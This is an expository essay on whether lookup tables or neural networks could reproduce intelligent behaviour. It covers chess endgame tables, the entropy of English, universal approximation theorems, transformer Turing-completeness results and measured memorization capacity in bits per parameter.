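Levesque concludes that Book A cannot exist, and that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even someone who has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks are numbers. So calling Book A "possible in principle" does not support Searle's argument, any more than imagining a perpetual motion machine would.

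Levesque then considers a book between the two. Suppose the person has a device that stores the full table of ten-digit sums. The table has 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque thinks is about the most anyone could build. The person uses the device to add the twenty numbers one after another, with some extra steps for carrying. Levesque says this is still addition, only in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, using the device once would be looking up the answer, not adding. He cares about whether the method extends to longer lists. Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle a list of any length, but Book A has a fixed number of pages and can't be extended.

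He also claims that every feasible way of getting the twenty-number sums right would count as addition, because the only alternative to looking up the total is to take the numbers apart and combine partial results. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove that some stranger method couldn't exist. His claims about the sizes are better supported, since anyone can check them. Whether a small program would also be evidence of intelligence in conversation is a harder question than whether Book B adds.

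### Chess, where people have built part of the table

Nobody has tried to build Book A, but programmers have spent decades building lookup tables for chess. An endgame table records the result of perfect play from every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Players and programs can then look up the best move.

Programmers build these tables by working backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis, which *Learning to Play* (2026) also credits with helping to solve whole games such as Nine Men's Morris and checkers. The method works like this:

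1. List every position with the chosen pieces, and mark as lost those in which the player to move is already checkmated.
2. Mark as won every position from which the player can move into one that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark as lost every position in which all the player's moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

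The chess endgame of king and rook against king has only 399,112 legal positions, according to *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018). Each added piece can be one of several kinds and stand on any free square, so the tables grow quickly.

| Pieces on the board | Size of the full set of tables | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.05 gigabytes | |
| 6 | 1.2 terabytes | about 170 times |
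| 7 | about 140 terabytes | about 117 times |

The first two sizes come from *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) and the third from the 2018 paper on proving chess conjectures. The seven-piece Lomonosov set, made by Zakharov and Makhnichev, covers more than 500 trillion positions. In one of them, a player can force checkmate, but it takes 545 moves if the opponent defends perfectly. It is hard to imagine a person finding that line of play, which the table gives one move per lookup.

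No eight-piece table existed in 2018, according to *Estimating Total Search Space Size for Specific Piece Sets in Chess* (2018). If adding an eighth piece again multiplied the size by about a hundred, the table would take up some 14,000 terabytes. A large data centre could hold that, but a table for the whole game would have to cover positions with up to 32 pieces.

Shannon estimated in 1950 that the whole game of chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions, by counting the ways to place a full set of pieces on the board. Pruss (2024), who uses a giant chess table to make the same point as Block, uses a round figure of 10⁴⁰. Storing a move takes about 12 bits, six for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it goes to. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table for 10⁴⁰ positions would fill more than a hundred Earths, and the table for 10⁴³ would fill about a twelfth of the Sun.

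So the laws of physics allow a complete chess table, though no one could ever make one. A table for conversation would have to be much larger. The best chess move depends almost entirely on the current position, so a chess table needs only one entry per position, no matter which games led there. But a sensible reply can depend on anything said earlier, so Block's table needs a separate entry for every possible conversation history.

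A chess program that can't look up a move has to compute one. Ordinary engines do this by search, trying out moves and replies many turns ahead. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts these engines, which find strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that they are the best, with the tables, which are perfect within their range.

A neural network can play chess well without searching. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the engine Stockfish to score the possible moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the network scores the available moves and picks the best, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is around grandmaster level.

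At four bytes per parameter, the network takes up about one gigabyte, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the seven-piece tables, and it plays from the opening position. Its training data contained about 15 billion scored moves, which cover a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰ positions, and most games soon reach a position that no one has played before. The network can't have stored those new positions, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another. However, it sometimes chooses a bad move, which an endgame table never does.

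The network's skill also comes from the great deal of search that Stockfish did, before training, to produce the scores. Much of the work was done beforehand, as it was with Block's programmers, although they had to write out every answer and Stockfish scored only a tiny sample of positions.

Monroe and Chalmers later reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that a network better at representing where pieces stand relative to each other matched the earlier one with about a thirtieth of the computation.

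### Storing only the likely inputs

One objection to these numbers is that a table doesn't need an entry for everything a judge could say, since nobody is going to type 500 random characters. Chess programmers already take advantage of this. Strong players tend to begin in a few familiar ways, so Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had a book of about 4,000 opening positions that grandmasters had selected by hand, in addition to its endgame tables.

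Levesque considers a version of this objection. Suppose Book A kept only 10²⁰ of its 10²⁰⁰ answers and said "unknown" for the rest. The chance that it kept the answer for a random list of numbers is one in 10¹⁸⁰. This argument works for sums because every list is equally likely, but it doesn't work for conversation, where some remarks are far more common than others.

For conversation, the size of the table depends on how predictable the text is. If each of 27 characters (the letters and the space) were equally likely, a character would carry about 4.8 bits. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that English carries only about one bit per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure from the probabilities a language model assigned to 925 Reddit stories. The model needed an average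 of about 3.7 bits per token, and a token is three or four characters long.

At one bit per character, there are about 2ⁿ likely texts of n characters, and these account for nearly all the text that people actually write. A table with far fewer entries would nearly always fail to find the judge's words. The effect on a single message of 500 characters is dramatic:

| What the table must cover | Number of possible messages | Growth with each character |
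|---|---|---|
| Any string of the 95 typeable characters | 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ | 95 times |
| Mostly common words | 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ | about 5.4 times |
| Text as predictable as ordinary English | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 2 times |

The first two counts are McDermott's. Restricting the table to likely messages removes more than 800 orders of magnitude, and the entries for one message would then fit within Shieber's estimate of what the universe can hold. A second message of the same length brings the number to about 10³⁰¹, which is too many. The restriction lowers the base of the exponential from 95 to 2, but the number of entries still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

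Shieber's calculation already includes this saving, because his 16.7 bits a second is based on one bit per letter. If the table had to cover every string of letters and spaces, his 36.6 seconds would fall to about eight.

The growth could be slower than exponential if English becomes more and more predictable as a text goes on, as it might, because a reader who has seen ten pages knows the subject, the characters and the style. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested this with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. The number of bits per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of web text, with no sign of levelling off, but it did seem to level off for poetry. If the bits per character fell to zero, the number of likely texts would grow more slowly than any exponential.

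This wouldn't make the table small enough. Decades ago Hilberg proposed that the bits per character fall in proportion to 1/√n, faster than the decline Scheibner and colleagues found in long texts. If he was right, and the hundredth character carries one bit, a text of n characters carries about 20√n bits in total. The universe-sized store would then have room for texts of about 930 characters instead of 610. The 1,200 words a judge types in an hour's test come to 6,000 characters, or about 1,550 bits, so the table would need some 10⁴⁶⁶ entries, but the store has room for only 10¹⁸⁴.

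A judge's questions also aren't a random sample of ordinary English. Someone who suspects a table can ask what a penguin would think of double-entry bookkeeping, then ask for the answer again with every noun replaced by a vegetable. Each such question is improbable, but there are a great many of them, and Shieber points out that one question the table doesn't cover is enough to expose it.

He also shows that if a machine replies sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and is tested on k sequences chosen at random, the probability that it does well on more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A defender of the smaller table can rightly reply that real judges don't choose at random from all possible sequences. But then the machine passes only as long as its judges keep to sequences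 it can handle, so its ability is much narrower than the ability to converse.

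## Universal approximation theorems and the network sizes they require

In 1989, mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. These universal approximation theorems give neural networks a guarantee like the lookup table's, with a similar weakness, because they put no limit on the size of the network. The easiest way to see why they are true is to build a lookup table out of neurons.

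### What the theorems state

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single layer of units between the input and the output, known as a hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. Write wⱼ for the weights of hidden unit j, bⱼ for the constant it adds and σ for its fixed function. With N hidden units, the output is a weighted sum:

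G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here σ can be any continuous function that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones, such as an S-shaped curve. By the theorem, for any continuous function f of such inputs and any error ε above zero, there is a finite N and a choice of weights and constants for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x.

The target function and the allowed error are fixed first, and the number of hidden units, N, can then be as large as they require. Cybenko points out that the weights may also need to be arbitrarily large.

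Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a more general version. Their σ can be any "squashing function", meaning one that never decreases and runs from 0 to 1, and it may be discontinuous. For continuous functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, they guarantee a small error at every point, as Cybenko does. For discontinuous functions the guarantee is weaker. Given a probability distribution over the inputs and any ε > 0, some network has an error above ε only on inputs whose total probability is below ε. Hornik (1991) extended the continuous case to any σ that is continuous, bounded and not constant.

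Many modern networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU grows without limit, so it isn't a squashing function, but subtracting a shifted copy of it produces one, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. The 1989 theorem therefore also holds for a ReLU network with twice as many units as the squashing network it replaces.

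The domain has to be bounded. With one input, every S-shaped unit settles near 0 or 1 as x grows, so the network's output approaches a constant. But sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so no finite network of this kind stays within 0.5 of it for every x. A finite table of sums also covers only a bounded range of inputs.

The continuity requirement does not rule out text, because a continuous function can take any values at finitely many separate points, such as the possible conversations in Block's test. Some network with one hidden layer therefore reproduces his entire table. Hornik and colleagues show that each output number needs at most one hidden unit per stored point. For single messages of 500 typed characters, that is up to 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ units per output number.

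### A network built as a lookup table

Cybenko supposes that there is a continuous function that networks can't approximate arbitrarily well and derives a contradiction, so his proof doesn't construct the network. Another standard proof is easier to picture.

A network can approximate x², for x between 0 and 1, with a staircase. A unit with a huge weight acts almost like a step, with output 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Subtracting a step at 0.4 from a step at 0.3 gives a bump that is 1 between the two thresholds and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the bump by 0.1225 gives it the height of x² at 0.35, its midpoint. Ten such bumps, one for each tenth of the range, form a staircase that is never more than 0.0975 away from x². Making the bumps half as wide roughly halves the error.

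With two inputs, the cells are squares. To pick out the square where the first input is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the second is between 0.6 and 0.7, the network adds the bump for the first range to the bump for the second. The sum is 2 inside the square, 1 in the rest of the two strips that cross there, and 0 everywhere else. In a second hidden layer, a unit with a threshold of 1.5 switches on only inside the square, and its outgoing weight is the value of the target function there. With d inputs, the threshold is d − ½.

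This network is a lookup table with smoothed edges. The first layer finds the input's cell, and the second selects the matching entry, which is stored as an outgoing weight. Because real units change gradually instead of jumping, the network blends neighbouring entries near cell edges. Whoever builds it has to know the target's value in every cell beforehand, as Block's programmers had to know every reply.

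| Number of inputs | Cells of side 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 784 (a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 dots) | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Each cell needs its own unit, so a network with 100 inputs would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe to be accurate to about one part in ten. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality. Cybenko wrote that most approximation problems would probably need "astronomical numbers of terms".

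### How size grows with accuracy

The severity of the curse depends on how smooth the target f is. Suppose f changes between any two inputs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Then the error in a cell is proportional to its side length h, so an error of ε requires h proportional to ε, and the number of cells grows as (1/ε)ᵈ.

A smoother function needs fewer cells because the builder can store a small polynomial in each one instead of a constant. If f has s bounded derivatives, the error is proportional to hˢ, and ignoring constant factors

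size ≈ (1/ε)^(d/s).

This agrees with the rate that *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) gives for older methods, which achieve a squared error of about (1/m)²ˢ with about mᵈ parameters. For a function of 100 inputs, halving the error requires the following increase in parameters.

| Smoothness s | Increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ times |
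| 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 2 times |

The required network size is manageable only if the function has nearly as many bounded derivatives as it has inputs. Dmitry Yarotsky later showed that very deep ReLU networks can halve the exponent in that size for functions with little smoothness, but the exponent is still proportional to the number of inputs, d.

### Barron's exception

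Barron found a class of functions for which the number of units doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. He treats a function as a mixture of waves of different frequencies, much as a chord is a mixture of notes. He multiplies the strength of each wave by its frequency and adds up the results:

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

where |f̂(ω)| is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. A large C means that the function oscillates a lot. If C is finite, there is a network with n S-shaped units in one hidden layer whose mean squared error, over inputs within distance r of the origin, is at most (2rC)²/n.

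The number of inputs doesn't appear in this bound. If r and C are both 1, 400 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1. With 100 inputs, the network has 40,801 parameters, whereas the grid had 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

The reason is similar to why opinion polls work. Barron shows that a function of this class is an average over an enormous collection of S-shaped units. If we draw n units at random from the right distribution, their average approximates the function with a squared error proportional to 1/n, however large the collection is. Likewise, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

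The units must suit the function being approximated, though. Barron proved that no method that combines n functions fixed in advance can guarantee a squared error smaller than order (1/n)^(2/d) for the whole class. With 100 inputs (d = 100), such a method might need 2⁵⁰ times as many terms to halve its squared error, while Barron's bound for networks requires only twice as many units.

For a bell-shaped hump in 100 dimensions, C is about 10, so the same accuracy takes at most 40,000 units. But Barron warns that C is often exponentially large in d, and then so is his bound on the number of units. He lists many functions with a moderate C and shows how to combine them by adding, shifting, rescaling and composing. He suggests that functions in science and engineering are often built up this way. That is plausible for a formula in physics, but nobody knows the value of C for the function that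 maps a conversation to a sensible reply.

### What depth adds

The networks discussed so far have one or two hidden layers. In 2016, Matus Telgarsky used a sawtooth function to prove that deeper networks can approximate some functions with exponentially fewer units.

For x between 0 and 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so two ReLUs make one tooth. A second copy of the pair that takes this output as its input traces one whole tooth as the first output rises and another as it falls. Each added layer doubles the number of teeth, so k layers with two units each produce 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth.

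The output of a network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs has a graph with at most N + 1 straight pieces. To stay less than ½ away from the sawtooth, this graph must cross the halfway height on every rise and every fall, 2ᵏ times in all. Each straight piece can cross that height only once, so the network needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575.

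Telgarsky's general theorem is that for every k, there are networks with about k³ layers and a fixed number of units per layer that no network with about k layers can approximate well unless it has about 2ᵏ units.

The deep network is small because it applies one operation repeatedly to its own results, much as a person adding long numbers by hand applies the carrying rule to each column in turn. This method does not reduce the size of the network needed for a function that lacks such repetition.

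### Shannon's counting argument

Most functions have no compact representation of any kind. Shannon proved this for switching circuits in 1949 with a counting argument, which is easiest to follow for circuits of logic gates that each combine two bits into one.

A function that takes n bits and returns one bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 256 for n = 3 and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ for n = 20.

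In a circuit with 20 input bits and 10,000 gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and takes its two inputs from the 20 input bits or the other gates. That gives at most 16 × 10,020² choices for each gate, or about 2³⁰·⁶, and about 2³⁰⁵⁸⁰⁰ for all 10,000 gates together. Even if every circuit computed a different function, circuits of this size would compute fewer than one in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the functions.

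Shannon showed that nearly every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, and that a small multiple of this number is enough for every function. For n = 20, 2ⁿ/n is about 52,000. A full lookup table has 2ⁿ entries, so for most functions even the smallest circuit has only about n times fewer gates than the table has entries.

The same counting argument applies to neural networks. There are 95⁷, or about 7 × 10¹³, strings of seven typed characters, and a yes-or-no question about them can have 2 to the power 7 × 10¹³ different sets of answers. If GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they have 2 to the power 2.8 × 10¹² possible settings. Networks of that size can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers, however they are trained. The family of neural networks is universal only because it includes networks of every size.

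The counting argument is less of a problem for neural networks than it sounds, because most functions of n bits look like the record of 2ⁿ coin tosses, and nobody wants to compute them. A circuit can add two 32-bit numbers with about 160 gates, five for each column, while most functions of 64 bits need about 3 × 10¹⁷. The counting argument doesn't show which kind of function a useful task is. For functions that somebody can describe explicitly, the best proven lower bounds are only a few times n gates. So nobody has shown that conversation needs an enormous circuit, and the fact that most functions need one is weak evidence that conversation does.

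### Transformers as approximators

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, each position collects information from other positions, weighted by how well they match it. A feed-forward layer then applies the same small network to each position separately.

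Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers are universal approximators too. For any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, there is a transformer of fixed width whose average error is as small as required. The number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, followed the same plan for the standard design and worked out the size:

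1. Feed-forward layers round each input number to one of M grid values.
2. A single attention layer gives each token a label that depends on the whole sequence, so the same word gets different labels in different sequences.
3. Further feed-forward layers go through the labels one at a time, and replace each with the required output.

The third step is a lookup table whose rows are arranged one after another in depth. For L tokens of d numbers each, with M grid values per number, it takes 2L × M^(dL) + 1 layers. Ten tokens of ten numbers each, with ten grid values, would need about 2 × 10¹⁰¹ layers. Real text needs fewer rows because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten.

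He and colleagues also proved a lower bound, apparently the first for transformers. They consider functions whose change between two inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them raised to a power α, where α is at most 1. To approximate such functions with error ε on an input of D numbers in total, a transformer needs at least about (1/ε)^(D/(4α)) blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and about (1/ε)^(D/α) blocks are enough. With 100 numbers, α = 1 and an error of 0.1, the number of blocks needed is between 10²⁵ and 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors.

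The lower bound comes from an argument much like Shannon's. Networks that can approximate every function in the class must be able to produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on a grid of about (1/ε)^(D/α) points. Networks with B blocks can do this for at most about B⁴ points, so B⁴ must be at least as large as the number of grid points. This B⁴ limit is probably too high. He et al. think better mathematics could raise the lower bound to (1/ε)^(D/2α), which would still be smaller than their construction.

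These bounds concern the hardest functions in the class, and others are much easier to approximate. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes work by Jiang and Li in which a transformer's error falls at a rate that depends on the structure of the target sequences as well as the size of the model.

### Transformers as computers

The constructions above use a transformer as a table. Other theorems show that a transformer can also follow a procedure, such as the carrying rule. These theorems use the Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the symbol on one square of the tape, writes a symbol there, and may move to a neighbouring square. It can run any program that an ordinary computer can, and a system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing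 complete.

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. For a longer computation, it has to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back. In a typical construction for simulating a Turing machine, each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and which way it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer has to work out where the machine now is on the tape, then find the last token that records a write to that square.

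A 2024 construction by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal uses a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, but the numbers inside it must be precise enough to distinguish the t positions in a computation of t steps. That takes about log₂ t bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only about 8 significant bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed "hard" attention, in which only the best-matching tokens count. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved the result for softmax when the network encodes the relative positions of tokens. Their construction is very slow because, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the number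 of tokens it writes grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Brösamle and Eckstein instead let the network grow slowly. Their transformer stores positions in binary, with a separate number for each bit. Every number is close to −1, 0 or 1, so rounding does little harm. To find the last token that wrote on a square, the transformer runs a binary search that needs one more layer each time the permitted length doubles.

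| Construction | Parameters | Bits of precision | Tokens written for t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | about log t | about t |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | about t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | about (log t)³ | about log log t | about t |

Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles log t, so the third construction needs about eight times as many parameters. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

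They tested whether size or precision matters more in practice by training small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and backtracking. Models with six layers did badly on puzzles that needed long chains of thought, up to about 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while doubling the precision to 32 bits made almost no difference. A larger model that periodically replaced its working with a summary solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each, although its training puzzles needed at most about 4,000 tokens. This is only one task, and the model was trained on a correct procedure, but it shows a small network following a procedure far beyond the lengths it trained on.

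Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, point out that most such results rely on a different transformer for each maximum length. They prove that a single transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. In the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, every extra "+ 1" changes the answer. But at finite precision the codes that mark positions eventually repeat, and the weight on any one token among very many can round to zero, so beyond some length the transformer can no longer tell all these sums apart.

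Qiao and colleagues show that, even when unlimited precision removes rounding, a transformer with L layers becomes less sensitive to individual earlier tokens as its input grows. In an input of length n, the effect of changing one such token shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, up to a constant factor. On a long enough input, the effect is too small to turn one confident answer into another.

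The limit provably disappears if the transformer runs in a loop with an external memory and simple tools, an arrangement known as an agent. Similarly, people can add numbers of any length on paper but not in their heads.

The impossibility result has little effect on the network size needed in practice. Nobody will type a sum with 10³⁸ terms, and the network in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction hardly has to grow to handle any length that somebody might type. The more practical concern is that trained models can fail at much shorter lengths, as the six-layer Sudoku models did.

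### What follows for scale

The universal approximation theorems rule out one way in which scale could fail. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest networks, which have no trainable hidden layer, can't compute certain simple functions. For example, such a network with two inputs can't detect whether exactly one of them is on, whatever its weights. If today's networks had the same kind of limit, adding parameters wouldn't help with some tasks. The theorems show that they don't, as long as the inputs are bounded in size. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails, the cause must be poor learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input doesn't determine.

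Many other methods are also sufficient in principle. Cybenko notes that sums of sine waves can approximate every continuous function on the same domain, and so can sums of exponentials. Nobody expects to build an intelligent machine by adding up enough sine waves, so this ability can't be what makes neural networks promising.

A stronger claim requires the task to have some structure that keeps the network small. A function might be very smooth for its number of inputs, have a small C in Barron's bound, or consist of one operation repeated many times. The most general case is a task with a fast program. For inputs of a fixed length, we can unroll a program that takes t steps into a circuit with somewhat more than t gates, and a few units of a neural network can compute each gate. So any task that a compact, fast program can do also has a compact network, even if a lookup table of its answers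 would be too large to build.

Many of the abilities people care about probably have this kind of structure. The chess network that plays without searching, for example, is far smaller than a full chess table. People hold conversations with a brain of roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If a computer can simulate what those connections do with a reasonable amount of computation, then some network far smaller than Block's table could converse as well as a person. We can't tell from the brain how large that network would be as a transformer, or whether training would find it.

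## Memorization in neural networks, in theory and in trained models

Training can turn a neural network into a lookup table, even when the examples contain no pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and cat. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on the result. One frog might now be labeled a ship and the next a cat, so a network could do well only by memorizing each image separately.

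A network with about 1.6 million parameters got all 50,000 training images right. On new images it was right 9.78 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The same network, trained with the same settings on the true labels, also got every training image right and classified 85.75 per cent of new images correctly.

A perfect score on the training examples therefore doesn't show whether a network has found a pattern or memorized a list. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the classical account, in which a model works on new data because it is too simple to fit everything. If that were the explanation here, the network would have made many errors on its training images when trained with the random labels.

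The same network can also learn the pattern in its training data while memorizing the exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

### How few parameters can store a list

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any outputs assigned to n distinct inputs of d numbers each.

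1. Multiply every point by the same d weights and add up the results, with weights that send each point to a different place on a line.
2. Give each point its own ReLU, with a threshold just below that point. The first unit is then on at every point, the second at every point except the first, and so on.
3. Set the output weights from left to right. The second unit is off at the first point, so its weight can correct the second answer without disturbing the first.

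Suppose the points land at 1, 2 and 3, the answers are 5, 0 and 4, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights are then 10, −30 and 48. At 3, the network computes 10 × 2.5 − 30 × 1.5 + 48 × 0.5 = 4. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network can memorize n points with only about √n parameters, provided that no two points are too close together. For a million points with yes-or-no labels, their network splits the points into about 1,000 groups of 1,000. It stores each group's labels in order as the binary digits of a single enormous weight, and a second weight records where the group's points lie. To label a point, the network finds the right group and reads off the digits with a version of Telgarsky's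 sawtooth.

This looks like a thousandfold saving, but each of those weights has at least 1,000 binary digits, so the labels still take up a million bits. No network can do better. A million yes-or-no labels can form 2^1,000,000 different lists, and the network needs a different setting of its parameters for each. W parameters of B bits each have 2^(WB) settings, so for n points with C possible labels

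W × B ≥ n × log₂ C.

This is Shannon's counting argument applied to a list. Vardi and colleagues prove a version that also counts the possible ways to connect the units, adding at most about W log W bits.

Developers usually train networks with 16-bit or 32-bit parameters. At 16 bits, a network with fixed connections needs at least 62,500 parameters for the million labels, and twice as many for two million. So a network's memorization capacity, the number of arbitrary input-output pairs it can store, can grow faster than its parameter count only if each parameter uses more bits.

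The same limit applies to transformers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that about √n parameters are enough to store the next token after each of n sequences, almost regardless of how long the sequences are. If the transformer must store a label for each of the L positions in every sequence, it needs about √(nL) parameters. In both cases the parameters need far more digits of precision than those of any real model.

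### Bits per parameter in trained models

By the counting limit, a 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a trained model actually stores, with this method:

1. Make a set of strings of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries 11 bits, and a string carries 704.
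2. Train a model of GPT-2's design on the strings for a million steps.
3. Work out from the model's probabilities how many bits somebody who had the model would still need to write the strings down. A model that has learned nothing leaves 704 bits per string, and a model that knows a string by heart leaves almost none. The difference is what the model has stored.
4. Repeat with more strings until the stored amount stops growing.

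Random strings have no grammar or facts to generalize from, so everything the model saves in step 3 must be memory. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 35,700 strings. Across all the sizes Morris and colleagues tried, 16-bit models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. They call their figures lower bounds, since training may miss parameter values that would store more.

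Other researchers get lower numbers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, puts capacity at 2 bits per parameter for invented biographical facts, even after rounding each parameter to 8 bits. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that learned random answers to four-token questions, and got 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 on one language model for an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model. The estimate is a lower bound, partly because the training was short. Some runs gave zero because the method ignores strings that a model has only partly learned.

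Researchers disagree most about how capacity grows with network size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers trained their networks too briefly and tuned them too little. Basareh's team gave one-layer transformers random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), showed them each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest network that got every fact right. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward layers together had 4,617 parameters.

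The 4,617 parameters are too few to hold all the facts. Each question had 16,640 possible answers, so an answer takes about 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can store only 148,000 bits. Most of the facts must therefore be in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token and made up 99 per cent of the network. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger sets, with signs of levelling off. Their logarithmic relationship therefore applies only to the parameters outside the embedding table, and their figure for the whole network is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's.

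| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the likely range for language models. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, the paper estimates it from the number of facts the model can recall.

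### What a trillion parameters could hold

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. If each stored reply takes 100 bits, the model has room for 36 billion entries. At roughly 5 bits per English word, that is enough to cover the likely messages of about seven words. There are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, likely messages of 20 words, so a table of replies to them would need a model with more than 10³¹ parameters for the first turn of a conversation alone.

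Using all 16 bits of every parameter would add less than one word to the seven. So no present model is a complete table of conversation, whichever estimate of bits per parameter is correct.

Present models can't be complete copies of their training text either. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that.

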